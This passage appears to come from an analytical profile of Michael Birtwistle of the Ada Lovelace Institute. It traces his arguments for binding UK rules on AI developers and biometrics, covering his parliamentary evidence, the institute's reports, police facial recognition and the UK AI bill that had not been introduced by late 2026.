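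The government changed in July 2024. That November, the new government's minister told the Lords that it would introduce binding requirements for the "handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate on the committee's report. This partly addressed Birtwistle's point about developers, although there was still no dedicated AI law two years later. The minister said the government would avoid new sector rules for everyone else using AI and continue to rely on existing regulators. This did not settle who would apply the principles in recruitment and benefits administration.

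## His case for binding rules on developers and biometrics, 2024 to 2026

The new government had not said what its promised requirements for AI developers would contain, and the Ada Lovelace Institute looked for answers in industries that already had strict rules. Birtwistle's profile on the institute's website features two reports from this period: *New rules?*, about those industries, and *An eye on the future*, about facial recognition and other biometrics. The fullest account in his own words is the evidence he gave to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025.

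### Lessons from other industries

Appearing before the Lords in October 2023, Birtwistle mentioned the Ada Lovelace Institute's work on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a possible model for regulating AI. The same month, the institute's *Mission critical* (2023) examined more broadly how governments regulate complex new technologies.

A company cannot sell a new drug in the US until it has convinced the FDA, usually with evidence from trials, that the drug is safe and effective. Under similar rules for AI, a developer would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, and a regulator could refuse permission.

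The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, and a trial can test it on people who have them. But a foundation model has no fixed list of uses, so no single trial could cover them all.

For *New rules?*, Davies and Smakman (2024) commissioned experts to write three British case studies, on medicines, financial services and the carbon emissions regime under the Climate Change Act 2008. The experts reviewed the literature and drew on interviews and workshops with specialists. Each study addressed the same five questions, including who bears the cost of compliance along the supply chain and how restrictions on access have affected research. Davies and Smakman then looked for common themes.

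They concluded that voluntary industry schemes cannot replace a regulator with real enforcement powers. They wanted AI products tested for safety and effectiveness, as medicines are, and suggested something like the stress tests that show whether a bank could survive a crisis. They also found that giving regulators a second duty to promote innovation or competitiveness can weaken safety without much public benefit. The finding was awkward for ministers, who were about to ask regulators to do more for growth.

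According to the report, monitoring products after they go on sale has worked poorly in some sectors, partly for lack of money. Gilbert + Tobin's *Rethinking the UK's approach to AI regulation*, a law firm's summary, cites the UK medicines regulator, which became more vulnerable to pressure from drug companies for quick decisions after deep cuts to its funding. A levy on industry could replace the money, but might give companies more influence over the regulator.

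Davies and Smakman proposed giving legal backing and more resources to existing bodies, such as the AI Safety Institute and the central team supporting regulators. British regulators had mostly developed gradually in response to harm, so Parliament could set up a basic system for AI and adjust it later. The evidence is suggestive at best. The case studies cover three sectors with statutory regulation and none that relies on voluntary rules, so they cannot show how much better statutory regulation works.

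*New rules?* does not list Birtwistle as an author. The cover labels it a law and policy report, which is his area, so he may have overseen the work.

### His argument to the human rights committee

Birtwistle made the argument himself before the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 29 October 2025. The committee published an uncorrected transcript, so neither the witnesses nor the members had been able to fix its mistakes. In one of them, he appears to say that the government set up the Office for AI "at" the CDEI, when the two were separate bodies.

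He began by saying the UK regulates AI "only incidentally and not well". Outside safety-critical fields such as medicine, very few rules apply to developing, fine-tuning, hosting, selling or buying it. He argued for changing this, first because the current risks are well understood. Automated decisions can discriminate on a large scale, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and any business can now buy software that scans CVs. The government had been studying AI for seven years and had two international reports on AI safety to draw on. He accepted that other risks, such as attacks on critical infrastructure and effects on the climate, were less certain, but thought it sensible to prepare for them.

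Sarah Kiden of the University of Southampton, who gave evidence alongside him, said that even technical researchers did not know what a good measure of safety would be. Her team had tried to write measures of cultural sensitivity for image generators, but the cultural experts they consulted objected that the subject could not be reduced to percentages or rankings. A regulator that has to approve a product needs to know how much bias is too much and how to detect it, even if Birtwistle is right that everybody knows biased hiring software exists.

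Companies that build on a biased model usually cannot audit it. Birtwistle therefore concluded that the law should give the people best able to manage a risk, mostly developers, a reason to do so.

Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster on the same panel, gave an example that supports this argument. Heart-tracing machines have suggested diagnoses to doctors since at least 1998, but doctors remain responsible because they are trained to understand how the machines work and where they fail. Fong did not know how to assign responsibility when nobody can explain how an algorithm reached its answer.

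Birtwistle ended with two recommendations. The first was to manage risk upstream, through technical standards, requirements that developers must meet before sale, and powers to remove products from the market. The second was to give existing regulators the money, remit and powers to deal with AI. He noted that the Equality and Human Rights Commission had said that its funding limited what it could do.

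He also wanted changes to liability rules. A developer that can pass the cost to its customers has less reason to fix a faulty model. Birtwistle thought the rules would probably need to "tweak" those incentives so that companies kept managing risks after a sale, and said the institute would publish a report on the subject that November. He suggested using public procurement in the same way. Kiden agreed that a buyer could refuse a product if its developer would not meet the buyer's conditions.

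Birtwistle said a legal analysis by AWO had found that people's means of enforcing their data and human rights would fail "in most cases for most people". If he meant the analysis in the institute's 2023 report, he overstated it, because the lawyers had found a usable right to redress in two of their three hypothetical cases. He may have meant a different analysis, since he dated the work to about 18 months earlier.

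### Whether to wait

Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked him whether it was better to regulate despite uncertainty or to wait and risk acting too late. Birtwistle said he did not accept that too little was known to regulate. He also thought people were wrong to see the choice as one between no rules and heavy regulation.

Parliament could start with requirements it would need anyway, such as transparency from the largest companies. It could pass a framework bill, which sets up institutions and lets them write the detailed rules later, as the Automated Vehicles Act did for self-driving cars. Or it could give the government a reserve power to take products off the market.

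These are good answers to the objection that any law would soon be out of date, but they are milder than the pre-sale requirements he recommended at the end of the session. Unlike a transparency duty, an approval system depends on an agreed test of safety. A framework bill would leave a regulator to work out that test.

The other witnesses were more hesitant, although neither opposed regulation. Kiden thought the UK might not have to rush, and quoted the engineer Missy Cummings as saying that it is sometimes good to be second. But she also mentioned reports of people killing themselves after talking to chatbots, which is a reason not to wait too long. Fong wanted firm rules for AI in medicine, citing the thalidomide disaster, but was unsure what the UK could learn from other countries.

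For AI in general, Fong favoured sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under close supervision while officials learn how they work. He reasoned that if the government relaxed its caution to gain the economic benefits, things would go wrong on a large scale, and it would need a way to contain them. He admitted he had no design for the sandbox. A sandbox would also do little about a chatbot that millions of people already use, whereas a power to withdraw products could help.

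By 2026 sandboxes were part of the government's growth policy. In June, Baroness Lloyd, a minister, told peers that a new regulating for growth bill would let businesses in any sector test products in sandboxes, according to Hansard (2026). She said regulation and growth were not a trade-off. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, objected that successful trials could lead ministers to disapply laws permanently. Fong had proposed sandboxes to contain harm, so this would be a rather different use.

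Birtwistle had already called the government's public position "uncritical and deregulatory". He pointed to its plan to cut the cost of regulation to business by 25%, its pressure on regulators to support growth and a new Act that made automated decisions easier. He added that the Competition and Markets Authority had dropped an investigation into Microsoft and OpenAI after a former Amazon executive replaced its chair. The timing doesn't show that the change of chair led to the decision. The transcript also wrongly calls the two companies' partnership a merger.

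### Facial recognition as a test case

Birtwistle used police facial recognition as an example of what happens when a technology spreads before Parliament has written rules for it. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. South Wales Police used it on Edward Bridges in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018, once while he was at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

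*An eye on the future*, the institute's May 2025 report, examined whether police had since put this right. The researchers checked national guidance from the College of Policing and the Metropolitan Police's own policy against the practices the court required. They found that these documents covered only some of the requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK*. They considered the position even less clear for newer uses, such as permanently installed cameras.

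The institute then argued that other biometric systems were even less likely to be lawful, since police use of live facial recognition had the most guidance. This goes a little too far, because the Bridges case concerned a public authority's duties under human rights law, and a supermarket looking for shoplifters has different legal duties. Thin guidance makes it harder to know whether the supermarket is complying, but doesn't make it more likely to be breaking the law.

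The report proposed a single law for police and private use of biometrics, with stricter duties for riskier systems, as in the EU's AI Act. An independent regulator would enforce the law and write binding codes of practice, according to *Biometric Technologies*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. The institute warned that a law covering only the police could encourage them to outsource surveillance to companies with fewer obligations (quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK biometric surveillance exists in ‘legal grey area’*).

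The law would also cover inferential biometrics, systems meant to detect emotion, attention or truthfulness. Network Rail has used Amazon's emotion recognition software at stations, although the science behind such systems is doubtful. Birtwistle told the human rights committee that these systems are a problem whether or not they are accurate.

His part in writing the report is unclear. Nuala Polo, the institute's UK public policy lead, spoke for it in Computer Weekly, and neither that article nor the one in Biometric Update mentions him.

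At the hearing, Birtwistle used the Bridges judgment to argue that clear law helps the people who want to use a technology. The court had told police what they needed to do, but five years later forces were complaining that the law was too unclear to use facial recognition with confidence. Lord Sewell replied that the Metropolitan Police had called facial recognition great at the carnival, where it "stopped a lot of harm". He had also suggested that people might just need to take some risks with AI and trust that all would be well.

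Birtwistle answered that the Met was unusually keen and that many other forces were much more nervous in private. He said they felt they were making decisions about human rights that ministers should make nationally. Nobody outside those conversations can check this. Birtwistle did not dispute the benefits, though Lord Sewell's only evidence for them was the Met's own assessment. Even if the Met was right about the carnival, a force elsewhere could still be unsure whether it was allowed to do the same.

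The government moved some way towards the institute's position. In May 2025 the Home Office told Computer Weekly that police already had to comply with existing law. By December it was consulting on a new legal framework for police use of biometrics and facial recognition. A 2026 letter published by UK Parliament asked how the Home Office tracks wrongful arrests, and cited the case of an Asian man whom police arrested over a burglary 100 miles away. The consultation was about law enforcement, so it left out the shops and employers that the institute also wanted the law to cover.

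### What the public wants

Birtwistle told the committee that 72% of people in the institute's research had said regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up 10 percentage points in two years. The implied earlier figure of 62% matches the institute's 2023 report. He attributed the evidence to the institute's national surveys with the Alan Turing Institute, but Fong repeated the 72% while describing an Oxford Internet Institute survey of over 3,700 people. Fong also said that 72% wanted more regulation, which is a different claim, because someone can feel reassured by a law without thinking it worth its drawbacks.

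Birtwistle seemed aware of this, because he said the institute's next poll had asked people about trade-offs. Respondents had put fairness, safety and social benefits ahead of economic gains, fast innovation and international competition. The figures that Lord Clement-Jones quoted to the Lords in June 2026 are more mixed. He said the institute had found that 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, but only 48% rejected lighter rules as a way to keep up with other countries. It is therefore less clear how much people would give up for a regulator.

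### The bill that did not arrive

MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026* reported the institute's view that ministers could publish a draft bill in April or May 2026 if they began consulting in late October 2025. But on 29 October, Birtwistle told the human rights committee that the consultation was rumoured to have slipped into the new year. He also expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT, because the government had said it was for "tomorrow's models, not today's".

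The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, contained no AI bill. When Lord Harper, a Conservative, asked why ministers had changed their minds, Baroness Lloyd said AI was a general-purpose technology and existing regulators understood their own sectors. The government had written to 19 of them in January to ask how they would enable safe innovation. Lord Holmes, who had called the debate, asked what would happen in a field with no competent regulator, much the same question Birtwistle had been raising since 2023.

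Some peers were glad to avoid a new regulator. Lord Young of Acton said that more red tape would favour large companies with compliance departments over start-ups. He argued that Anthropic had sent its Mythos model to the AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute) for testing because companies have a commercial reason to care about safety. Anthropic had also chosen not to release Mythos to the public, but Lord Watson doubted that every developer would do the same.

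On 13 July the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated AI regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when they caused harm. It praised the AI Security Institute's expertise but said testing still depended on companies' cooperation and did not lead to enforcement, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In 2023 Birtwistle had told the Lords that the Ada Lovelace Institute took no position on creating a new body, and in October 2025 he was still asking for stronger existing regulators. MLex's summary doesn't mention him, so it is uncertain whether he helped change the institute's position.

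A week later Andy Burnham became Prime Minister. He appointed Kanishka Narayan as the first dedicated AI minister. According to the law firm TLT (2026), Narayan promised to act on AI's "material risks" through regulation. By the autumn Narayan was saying that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, reports that Narayan argued Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Such limits do not protect Britain from models that companies train abroad and sell there.

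Two parliamentary committees wanted more. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that responsibility for preventing harm should sit with those best able to prevent it. This is very close to Birtwistle's argument, but he was one of many witnesses, and others had made similar points. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the rules for AI, including legal powers to access models, evidence of safety before release, a power to stop dangerous systems, and liability. The government's reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, when campaigners complained to the Prime Minister in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

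Birtwistle's last known comment on the bill, his evidence of October 2025, predates an objection from Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary. Reynolds told the BBC in December 2026 that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

The risk is real, because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU and a developer could leave it out without losing much. But Birtwistle had told the committee that almost all the major AI companies had signed up to the EU's special rules for powerful general-purpose models, which is some evidence against it. Similar British rules would add little to those companies' costs, whereas a separate British approval process would give them more reason to delay a release. Reynolds's objection also doesn't apply to much of what Birtwistle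 asked for. Ministers could fund the equality regulator properly, or pass a law on police facial recognition, without giving any developer a reason to withhold a model.
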